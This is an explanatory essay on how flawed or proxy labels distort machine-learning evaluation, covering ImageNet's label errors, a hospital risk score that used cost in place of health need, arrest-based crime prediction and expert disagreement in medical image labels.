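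Beyer and colleagues scored the original labels against their new ones, as if the original labels were a system's answers. The original labels, which had defined the correct answers, scored 90.02%, slightly below two systems that scored 90.55% and 90.54%. The margin is small, and the new labels could include only what a system or the original label had suggested. A clearer sign of trouble is that gains on the original labels came with smaller gains on the new ones as systems improved. Each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the systems, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Still, only one pair of the ten best systems changed places, and their scores on the original labels had differed by a tenth of a point.

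*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examines label errors in ten well-known test sets of pictures, text and sound. Software flagged examples where a trained system's prediction conflicted with the label, and for most datasets five workers then judged each one. The authors estimate that on average at least 3.3% of a test set's labels are wrong, with rates ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for quick sketches. In ImageNet, the software flagged 5,440 validation pictures, and the workers confirmed errors in 2,916 of them, or 5.8% of the validation set.

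Not all of these are label errors by ImageNet's own rules. Most workers preferred the system's answer on 1,428 pictures and accepted neither answer on 293. On 597 others they saw both things, so the original label correctly answered the original question, and on another 598 they reached no majority. That leaves about 1,700 clear errors, or 3.4%.

Experts who spent over a minute on each picture, compared with the crowd's five seconds, found problems with 16% of the pictures that the software had *not* flagged. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put the total share of pictures with problems nearer 20%. Again, about half of these show both things. On the experts' figures, roughly 9% of ImageNet's validation labels name something that isn't in the picture.

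Correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 systems largely unchanged on the full test, but nearly reversed it on the 1,428 correctable pictures alone. There, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if such pictures made up 9% of the test instead of 3%, and they warn companies with messier data that the top-scoring system may not be their best choice. Part of the reversal is probably an artefact, because the proposed corrections came from a ResNet-50's predictions, so the correctable pictures are ones that this kind of network gets right.

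### The labels in 2026

Volkov and colleagues have now relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures, using seven annotators they trained. The annotators studied each category's pictures before writing its definition, and saw suggestions from AI models as they worked. The team found about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that contain nothing from the list. A third of the pictures have more than one valid label.

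The team had to revise its guidelines, which it had expected to write only once. It first told annotators to label every visible object, but the number of labels then depended on how long each annotator was willing to zoom in, so the team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight. Earlier audits' estimates of the share of pictures with several labels ranged from 11% to 22%, and such estimates will always depend on a rule like this one. Some categories also no longer matched their dictionary definitions. "Tiger cat", for example, contained striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. In such cases, the team preferred to rewrite the definition to fit the pictures rather than remove pictures.

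The new labels raise some systems' accuracy much more than others'. EVA-02, which learned from ImageNet's training labels, stays at about 91%, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rises from 72.5% to 77.6%. The gap between them shrinks from 19 points to 14. Of the ten systems, the top two and the bottom three keep their places, and the five in the middle change order. On pictures with one valid label that differs from the original, GPT-5.4 is right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. This supports Northcutt and colleagues' finding without depending on a ResNet-50, although the AI suggestions may have influenced the annotators.

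Even trained annotators miss things. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier round, covering 625 categories, in which they went back to pictures where GPT-4o had disagreed with the annotators. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own.

ImageNet's old labeling errors have spread to newer benchmarks. Researchers often build "hard" benchmarks from pictures that systems get wrong, which also selects pictures whose labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) traced 5,464 pictures in such benchmarks back to ImageNet's validation set, and 32% of them had no correct label. Most researchers still use the labels from 2012.

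### The case for a shared, fixed test

Laboratories have a good reason to keep using the original labels. If each one corrected them in its own way, nobody could compare this year's results with last year's or with a rival's. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits the field's progress to the competition, in which every group trained on the same pictures and faced the same hidden test, and argues that a large dataset alone would not have been enough. With five answers allowed per picture, the winning system's error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, when the competition ended. The 2012 winner, AlexNet, was a large neural network, while its main rivals relied on features that people had designed. Because all the systems were scored on the same test, AlexNet's lead was hard to explain away, and neural networks soon became the dominant method in the field.

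Beyer and colleagues note that techniques which raised ImageNet scores usually worked on other tasks too. Recht and colleagues cite a study by Simon Kornblith and others, who retrained ImageNet systems on other picture collections and found that those with higher ImageNet scores usually did better there as well. These findings, and the fact that systems kept their ranking on new pictures, are strong evidence that a benchmark with many faulty labels can still show which method is better, as expected when the label errors are unrelated to the systems' own mistakes.

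The evidence is strongest for systems that learned from the same labels. It is weaker for comparing EVA-02 with GPT-5.4, because only EVA-02 could have learned the patterns in ImageNet's labels. The evidence also doesn't show that a score is meaningful on its own. In 2015, people called the ResNet network's 3.57% error rate superhuman because a trained person had an error rate of about 5%, but some of that person's errors came from not knowing that a category existed.

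The organisers split the validation and test pictures at random, so about 12% of the test labels should be wrong too. To reach an error rate of 2.25% in 2017, the winner must have included the wrong label among its five answers for most of those mislabelled pictures. This is harmless for two snakes that look alike, since a system can list both, but it means that an error rate near 2% measured success at predicting labels more than at recognising objects. Publishing scores on both the 2012 labels and the corrected ones would keep the historical comparison and show where it misleads.

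### Labels for people

Because WordNet has many nouns for kinds of people, the full ImageNet database had 2,832 categories of people. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew public attention to these categories. Their *Excavating AI* describes a photograph of a smiling woman in a bikini with labels including "slattern" and "trollop", and one of a young man drinking beer labeled "alcoholic". Paglen's *ImageNet Roulette* presents a program trained on the same categories. He calls the program a provocation meant to expose them.

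Crowd agreement can't validate a label like "alcoholic", because a photograph can show that a man is drinking beer but not whether he is dependent on alcohol. If most workers say yes, they have agreed on a stereotype, and more votes would only make the label look better supported. Deng and colleagues treated the lack of a majority on any picture as a sign that pictures can't illustrate a category, but workers who share a stereotype easily reach a majority.

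*Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), the maintainers' own review, reaches a similar conclusion. It considers whether each category is offensive and how imageable it is, meaning how readily the word brings a picture to mind, and concludes that at most 158 of the 2,832 categories should remain. Crawford and Paglen said in a statement printed in The Art Newspaper (2019) that the maintainers would remove half of the 1.5 million pictures in the person categories. They welcomed the decision but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper problems.

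The removals made almost no difference to the benchmark, because only three of its 1,000 categories are for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Wired (2019) pointed out that systems used in research and products typically learned from this smaller set, so most of them never learned the insulting labels. This limits the damage that the labels in Crawford and Paglen's examples could have done through the benchmark, but it also means the clean-up changed little in practice.

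The maintainers acknowledge that people also remain in pictures from other categories, such as bystanders and owners in photographs of pets, household objects and sports. The pictures came from web searches, and the procedure Deng and colleagues describe has no step for asking anyone's permission. Volkov and colleagues state that their relabelling does not address where the pictures came from or which categories are objectionable. Paglen told Wired that the makers of such datasets "seem to have had no idea what's in them", since these labels had apparently gone unexamined for ten years. The ImageNet team replied that its work on fairness was continuing.

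Crawford and Paglen object more broadly to sorting people by appearance, which they regard as a political act whatever the labels are. This doesn't justify rejecting every label for people, since a wetsuit and an air tank are good evidence that somebody is a scuba diver. The objection is much stronger for labels about character or health, because a photograph doesn't contain the evidence to support them.

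## A hospital risk score: recorded cost as the measure of need

ImageNet's auditors could find wrong labels by looking at the photographs again, but that kind of check finds nothing when every label accurately records the wrong thing. The best-documented case is a commercial program that American hospitals use to decide which patients get extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained its scores for patients at one large academic hospital, the data behind the scores, and the patients' later medical records, a combination outsiders rarely get to see.

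### The programme and its label

The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex health problems a team of nurses, additional appointments and help in coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who will benefit most. Because nobody can observe that benefit in advance, hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest health needs will benefit most, and buy software to predict need. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

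The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied calculates a risk score from a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. At this hospital, patients above the 97th percentile (the top 3% of scores) automatically qualified for the care programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the patient's doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

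To train such a program, a developer needs a label for how much care each past patient turned out to need, but no record contains that number. The developer instead used each patient's total medical cost in the following year. Health need was the target construct, the thing people care about, and cost was a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in its place.

### Calibrated for cost but not for health

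The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, so the researchers also looked at blood tests and blood pressure readings. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The difference in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a 30% difference in death rates.

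A score is calibrated across groups for an outcome if patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. This score is calibrated for cost but not for health.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
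| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Both results can be true because the link between illness and spending differs by race. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions.

This gap does not appear in the overall averages, because the average Black patient cost more per year ($8,442) than the average White patient ($7,540). But Black patients also had more chronic conditions, 1.9 on average against 1.2 for White patients, so spending per condition was roughly $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. Black patients also had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, and lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists.

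Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad reasons. Poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor, even when insured, because of transport, work or childcare. Race may also affect care directly, through discrimination or lack of trust. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

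To measure the disparity's effect, the researchers simulated its removal. They compared White patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it, and swapped them when the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is not a forecast of what a better program would achieve, because the simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be and replaced White patients only with Black patients, never with sicker White ones. When the researchers trained a real program to predict illness, 26.7% of the patients in its top 3% were Black.

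### Two equally ill patients

An invented example shows how the disparity arises without the program knowing anybody's race. Suppose a program has learned this rule:

predicted cost = $1,000 × number of chronic conditions + 0.8 × last year's cost

The hospital enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $13,000.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Last year's cost | Predicted cost | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
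| A | 4 | $12,000 | $13,600 | yes |
| B | 4 | $7,000 | $9,600 | no |
| C | 8 | $7,000 | $13,600 | yes |

Patients A and B are equally ill. A saw several specialists last year, while B could not take time off work and missed appointments. If B misses them again next year, B's care will cost $9,600, as the program predicted, and the loss will be zero. More training data would not help, because the program already predicts cost correctly, which is the task its developer set.

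Patient C also cost $7,000 last year, and at that level of spending a patient needs eight conditions to reach the score that A reaches with four. A and C have the same score and go on to cost the same, so the score is perfectly calibrated for cost, even though C is sicker, with twice as many conditions as A.

Jaton gets the direction of this bias wrong. In a list of harmful algorithms, he cites the study as an example of programs that "consider Black patients riskier than White patients". The score rated Black patients as *less* at risk than equally ill White patients. The average Black patient did score slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th, but that difference is too small for a group with so much more illness. The mistake is easy to make because a high risk score usually harms the person who receives it, for example in a court. Here a high score brings extra nurses,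 so patients are harmed when their score is too low.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three programs of their own on the same inputs, which excluded race, and changed only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each program scored highest, in data held out of training.

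| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubles the Black share of the selected group. The patients selected also account for about a quarter less of the hospital's total spending. But these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the selected patients' share of avoidable costs is almost the same under both labels, at 18.7% with total cost and 18.2% with chronic conditions. A hospital that cares only about its budget therefore has little reason to prefer total cost, and it would do better with avoidable cost.

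After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the developer then replaced the cost label with an index combining cost and health, keeping the inputs and training method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, but the result comes from an experiment on the developer's own data. When the study came out, a version for hospitals was still a goal for a later release.

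### The developers' side

Cost has advantages as a label. Insurers already record it for every patient in the same unit, so it is easy to use and check. No such record exists for need. The programmes also exist partly to save money, and predicting cost was normal practice. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used risk-scoring programs, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

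In October 2019 two New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which sells the program as Impact Pro, to show that the program was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. This is true but doesn't answer the regulators' complaint, because hospitals were using the score to find patients who needed care. According to the study, the score was biased as a prediction of need even though it predicted cost well.

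Doctors corrected very little of the disparity. In a 2019 news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Optum, the UnitedHealth business that develops the program, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals are also meant to rely on other information, above all doctors' expertise. The study tested this. The hospital enrolled only 1.3% of patients, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands.

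The lack of a direct record of need is a harder problem. The developer didn't have to use cost alone, since it later built the combined label from data it already had. But a count of chronic conditions is a proxy too. It gives a mild thyroid problem the same weight as heart failure and misses undiagnosed illnesses. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, warn that a diabetes label based only on doctors' diagnoses could underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care. Neither cost nor illness measures how much a patient would gain from the programme, which is what hospitals originally wanted to know.

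### Arrests in place of offences

Many prediction programs depend on proxy labels. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a British government program for detecting benefit fraud that used inaccurate claims as its label, although honest mistakes also make a claim inaccurate. The most debated example is in criminal justice, where courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data record only whether the police arrest that person again. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida, predicts rearrest.

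Developers can use arrests for any offence as the label, or only arrests for violent offences. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes this as a choice between more plentiful data and more meaningful data. A person who is unlikely to be violent may be very likely to be arrested for drug possession, so a label that covers every arrest mixes two different risks.

In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested the common view that arrests for violence are a nearly unbiased record of offending. They examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Within a state, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders at higher rates,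 mostly because arrest rates were lower in places with a larger share of Black offenders. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

Earlier research found the opposite pattern for drug and traffic offences, where police choose whom to stop, with members of racial minorities facing a higher risk of arrest. The direction of the bias depends on the offence and the place, so no single correction would make arrest data match the offences committed. These results also cover only crimes the police knew about. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that scores trained on arrests can severely underestimate the risk of reoffending for some groups, such as sex offenders.

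A proxy label also changes which inputs are useful. Developers usually give a program all the information they have, assuming it can ignore whatever doesn't help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that extra information can make the results worse. For example, suppose two people were each arrested twice last year. Police make an arrest for one in two offences in the first person's neighbourhood and one in five in the second's, so the first person committed about four offences and the second about ten. Suppose also that the average in both neighbourhoods is six offences, and people tend to move halfway back towards the average the following year.

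| Neighbourhood | Offences last year | Arrests last year | Expected offences next year | Expected arrests next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Lightly policed | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1.6 |

A program given the neighbourhoods will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, and a court that reads this as a risk of crime will rank the two people the wrong way round. A program given only their arrest records will rank them equally, which is less wrong. In general, an input should be left out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with more of the proxy and less of the real outcome, or the reverse. This rule is hard to apply because nobody can observe the real outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had 25,918 real arrest records but had to simulate the offending, and leaving out location helped under some of their assumptions and hurt under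 others.

The hospital data offer a firmer test because they include a measure of health. The researchers trained two models to predict cost, one on all the available data and the other on current health alone, without past costs, age, sex or race. At every size of care programme, the model trained on current health selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. A hospital that has only a cost label can therefore reduce the harm by removing past spending, the number that separated patients A and B, from the inputs. Milliman, a rival developer, already leaves past cost out of its risk models, but its reason is that poor care can lead to unnecessary treatment and inflate a patient's score.

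### Why fairness tests on the proxy miss the fault

Researchers often test a program for bias by comparing its results across groups, but most such tests treat the recorded label as the truth. The hospital score did well on the obvious tests. It was calibrated for cost, and a comparison of selection rates would not have suggested bias against Black patients, who made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold and 11.9% of the sample. Coots and colleagues argue that equal selection rates are a poor test of fairness in medicine, since groups can differ in their actual risk. They still consider the hospital score biased, because it diverted help from sicker patients to healthier ones.

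Using the proxy to fix a program can make matters worse. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, trained a cost model on an artificial copy of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. In this data, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score, which looks like an error to correct. Adding race to the inputs evened out the costs at the 55th percentile, but the gap in chronic conditions grew. A program given a patient's race can learn that Black patients cost less at a given level of illness, and will then lower their scores.

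Mhasawade and colleagues could see this only because they had the number of chronic conditions, which they treated as an unbiased measure of health. They leave open how anyone could detect a biased proxy without an unbiased measure to compare it with, and there may be no unbiased measure of criminal offending.

Collecting more data about a neglected group doesn't solve the problem either. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training portion of seven datasets, either by removing members of a disadvantaged group or by changing some of their favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They found that removing people did less harm than is usually thought, and that biased labels could do far more, particularly when other inputs revealed who belonged to the group. The test data they call unbiased is only data they had not altered.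 One of the seven datasets is from COMPAS, so its test labels record arrests.

### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Coston proposes a different kind of check, for what psychologists call discriminant validity: a measure of one thing should not really be measuring another. A questionnaire for depression, for example, should not mainly detect anxiety. For a prediction program, Coston asks whether the score predicts the outcomes it is meant to predict better than something it has no business predicting, such as race. The test has three steps:

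1. Convert the score into a probability for each outcome separately, using data set aside for the purpose.
2. Calculate the loss for each person and each outcome.
3. Test statistically whether the loss is larger for the forbidden outcome than for the intended ones.

If it is, the program passes. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the program may be at fault or there may be too little data.

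Coston first tried this test on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and earlier grades. The intended outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but not for race, which was predicted better than any of the three intended outcomes for 91% of applicants. A version trained to hide race did not pass either. With COMPAS, Coston compared rearrest within two years with two forbidden outcomes, being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS clearly failed for age and narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

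These results are weaker than they look, because rare or very common outcomes are easy to predict. In the law school data, 93% of people are White. A program with no information about the applicants could give everyone a 93% chance of being White and have an average loss of about 0.25, while giving everyone a 50% chance of above-median grades would produce a loss of 0.69. Coston intends the conversion in step 1 to remove such differences, but it can't, because 93% and 50% are already the best probabilities for a score that contains no information. A model could therefore fail the test for race without having learned anything about race. Age in the COMPAS data has a similar problem, because even in the highest-scoring tenth, only a third of defendants were under 25.

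Another of Coston's measures avoids this difficulty. It gives the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen person with a given characteristic above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance, however common the characteristic is. The law school model reaches 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades, which supports the concern about that model. For COMPAS, the figures are 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race, which are too close to support a firm conclusion.

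Coston did not run the test on the hospital score. If the score passed with cost as the intended outcome and race as the forbidden one, that would show only that it predicts cost better than it predicts race, which no one disputed. Coston acknowledges the same limit for rearrest. To expose the fault in the cost label, an analyst would have to enter illness as the intended outcome and cost as the forbidden one. The analyst would need to suspect the label already and have a separate record of illness.

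## Medical images: the expert's reading as the correct answer

The hospital risk score used cost as its label because nobody had recorded need. Medical scans usually come with a more direct label, because a trained doctor has looked at the scan and written down what it shows. Developers of diagnostic software often treat that reading as the correct answer. It carries more authority than a crowd worker's vote, but another doctor might have read the same scan differently.

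### Where a diagnosis label comes from

A developer with 10,000 scans can get labels in several ways, and the same score means something different with each.

| Source of the label | What "90% accurate" claims | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor's reading | The tool agrees with this doctor nine times in ten | The doctor's slips and habits count as truth |
| A panel's vote, average or joint decision | The tool agrees with the panel | Mistakes that the whole panel makes remain |
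| Text from old reports, or diagnosis codes | The tool agrees with what doctors wrote down | Anything left out of the record counts as absent |
| Biopsy | The tool agrees with a pathologist who examined the tissue | Only patients who worried a doctor have one |
| Later outcome | The tool's answer fits what happened to the patient | It takes years, and some patients never come back |

Developers who rely on old records know about the gaps in them. For *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, Högberg (2025) interviewed 15 medical-AI researchers in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. One, who trains software to find abnormalities in ultrasound scans, pointed out that an abnormality missing from the register may still have been found. He called his labels "assumptions you need to make". Another, who works with diagnosis codes, estimated that doctors use perhaps a hundred of the thousands available.

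### Five tools in one hospital

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months of 2019 observing the radiology department of a large American hospital they call Urbanside. They followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, who were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. All five tools had good published scores. Most of these were AUC scores, the ranking measure that Coston applied to COMPAS, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The brain tool's scores instead measured the overlap between outlines.

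| Tool | Published score | Labels behind the published score | Labels in the hospital's own trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outlines by four experts, checked by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three children's radiologists | Average of two |
| Urgent chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Agreement of two |
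| Cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist |
| Breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist |

The managers first looked at the published scores, then checked who had supplied the labels. One said she would trust a bone-age tool more if experienced paediatric radiologists had labelled its data than if college students had. The hospital then tried the tools on its own images, and all five performed disappointingly. The brain tool's outline included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

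The managers looked for an explanation in their own labels. They projected one of the hospital's brain-tumour outlines on a screen, found it patchy, and discovered that each of them would have drawn it differently. Their field has several standards for outlining tumours, which give different results. A manager working on bone age admitted to having no idea how good the experts were.

Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of knowledge to explain what the managers found. Know-what is the recorded verdict, such as "malignant". Know-how is the radiologist's practice in reaching that verdict, which includes comparing the scan with last year's, reading the patient's history, ordering another test and asking a colleague. A tool trained on labels receives only the verdicts. The ultrasound tool, for example, judged each lesion from two cropped images, and a manager objected that it ignored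 important clinical information.

The distinction fits the ultrasound tool well, but it can't explain an outline that includes the scalp, which no radiologist would draw under any standard. The managers also noticed that the brain tool's developers had used much cleaner images than the hospital's. That difference alone can make a tool perform badly, even if every label is right. Högberg and colleagues cite a model whose performance fell by 47% on newly collected MRI data, because undocumented processing had made the published data artificially easy. Lebovitz and colleagues report the managers' reactions to the hospital's trials but not the scores, so readers can't tell how much of the disappointment came from the labels.

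A manager complained that the radiologists in the mammogram tool's published study had not looked at earlier images, which would be malpractice in ordinary clinical work. The developers had arranged this so that the radiologists and the software would have the same information. Lebovitz and colleagues treat these radiologists as the source of the labels, but by their own account the published labels were biopsy results. The radiologists more likely supplied the human score that the tool beat by 0.11. If so, the labels were sound, but the comparison was unfair to the radiologists because they lacked information they normally use.

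Despite doubts about the labels, the hospital went ahead with the brain, bone-age and chest tools, whose published scores all rested on expert readings, while the two breast tools, whose scores drew on biopsies and follow-up, stalled. One manager called the existing way of measuring brain tumours "horrible", so even a flawed tool could be an improvement. The chest tool only moved urgent cases up the queue, and a radiologist would still read every X-ray. The ultrasound tool slowed doctors down by making them draw boxes around each lesion. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023), the same researchers advise managers to check the ground truth behind a tool's reported performance. This is good advice, but at Urbanside the consequences of a mistake and the quality of the existing method mattered at least as much.

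### How much experts disagree

Experts often disagree even when they examine tissue under a microscope. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), a panel of pathologists diagnosed 792 suspected cases of melanoma, a skin cancer, and related growths. They all agreed on 53.5% of cases. At least five agreed on 90.9%, so a majority vote would nearly always have produced a label, but it would have hidden dissent in over a third of all cases. The panel was unanimous on only 10 of 73 melanomas that had not yet spread into deeper skin. Its diagnosis differed from the local pathologist's in 14.9% of cases.

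The same doctor can also read the same image differently at different times. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research showing this for radiologists' bone-age readings. This inconsistency limits how well a tool can score when it is graded against one reader. Suppose a radiologist sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal twice and gives the same answer on 90% of them. If her slips are random and equally likely on every image, she gives something other than her usual answer about 5% of the time. A tool that always gave her usual answer would match only about 95% of her readings.

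Experts disagree most on the images that software also gets wrong. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) compared such images of skin lesions with a control group, using scales on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Dermatologists' agreement with the official label fell from 0.61 on the control images to 0.08 on the difficult ones. Their agreement with one another fell less, from 0.456 to 0.275. The study concludes that the difficult images are inherently ambiguous. But the dermatologists agreed with each other more than with the label on these images, which suggests that they misread some images in the same way or that some labels are wrong. As with ImageNet's "hard" pictures, choosing images that software gets wrong also tends to select images with faulty labels.

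### How teams settle on a label

*Zones of (un)certainty* (2026), a study of people who label heart scans, describes an annotator trying to mark calcium in the arteries. Each image shows a slice three millimetres thick, and calcium that seems to be in one organ can look different in the next slice or when the patient lies in another position. The annotator must still assign it to one place, and the finished label does not show that the choice was difficult.

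Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, studied labelling teams that included subject experts and found three patterns of work, which they call principled, iterative and improvisational design. Högberg and colleagues quote them as saying that the names and meanings of labels are "malleable, changeable, and negotiable". At Urbanside, for example, managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" before trying the chest tool, which altered how many X-rays would go to the front of the queue. The managers were building a queue, and for that purpose "abnormal" meant something closer to "urgent".

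Money and regulation also shape labels. For *Ground Truth Or Dare*, Zając and colleagues (2023) worked with three health-technology organisations and found that regulations and commercial pressure constrained a dataset before anyone labelled an image. One of Högberg's interviewees had neurologists paint each region of the brain onto scans by hand. A single brain could take a neurologist a whole day, so few projects can afford to have three neurologists paint every brain.

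Teams also choose whose readings to trust. A researcher working on breast cancer told Högberg that one hospital can be four times as accurate as another in extreme cases, so his team prefers data from elite university hospitals. This probably gives better labels, but the resulting tool may work best on the patients and scanners of elite hospitals. Another interviewee worried that software trained on one hospital's images would recognise disease only in images from one manufacturer's machines.

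### Keeping the disagreement in the score

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, tried to measure how much a system's score depends on ignoring disagreement. They used an existing dataset of skin photographs covering 419 conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered possible in each case. The standard method gives a dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, adds up the weights, and takes the condition with the highest total as the correct answer.

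Suppose three dermatologists look at a dark red spot, and each puts a different condition first.

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | haemangioma | melanoma |
| B | melanoma | haemangioma |
| C | mole | haemangioma |

Haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. Melanoma scores 1.5 and mole scores 1, so the three diagnoses receive 44%, 33% and 22% of the total. The official answer is haemangioma, although only one of the three dermatologists put it first, and a system that answers "melanoma" is marked wrong.

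Stutz and colleagues treat these shares as an estimate instead of a fact:

1. They draw 1,000 alternative sets of shares, scattered at random around the estimate. A setting for how far they trust the dermatologists controls the scatter, and more trust means less scatter.
2. In each set, they take the condition with the largest share as the correct answer and score the system against it.
3. They average the scores.

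With the trust setting at 9, the shares in the example follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 4, 3 and 2. Haemangioma has the largest share in about 58% of the draws, melanoma in 30% and mole in 12%.

| System's answer | Score with one fixed label | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Haemangioma | 1 | 0.58 |
| Melanoma | 0 | 0.30 |
| Both, when the test allows two answers | 1 | 0.88 |

The fixed label hides the difference between the first system and the third, which matters a great deal to a patient with melanoma. Stutz and colleagues give a real example in which six dermatologists were divided mainly between haemangioma and melanoma. Haemangioma is narrowly ahead on the standard weights, so any system that listed it would get full marks under a fixed label. One system included haemangioma but not melanoma in its three answers, and its average score was 0.52 or 0.70, depending on which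 of two statistical models produced the draws. Another system listed both conditions and scored 0.99 or 1.

The top answer was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the dataset's cases. By contrast, in a standard test of 10,000 everyday pictures, Stutz and colleagues found only 178 where the top answer came first in less than 99% of draws. Scoring against fixed labels usually overstated the skin systems' accuracy. At a medium level of trust, a system's accuracy (counting three answers per case) varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. When systems had to name the two or three most plausible conditions exactly, their scores fell much further and their ranking changed.

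Even with the conditions grouped into three risk levels, many cases still had evidence for more than one level. The dermatologists' rankings therefore don't determine which cases are high-risk, so "accuracy on high-risk cases" has no single value.

The right level of trust is unknown, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of levels. They also asked two dermatologists to informally review some of the most uncertain cases. The dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a little to careless labelling. Having more experts read the photographs would not settle such cases, though a biopsy might.

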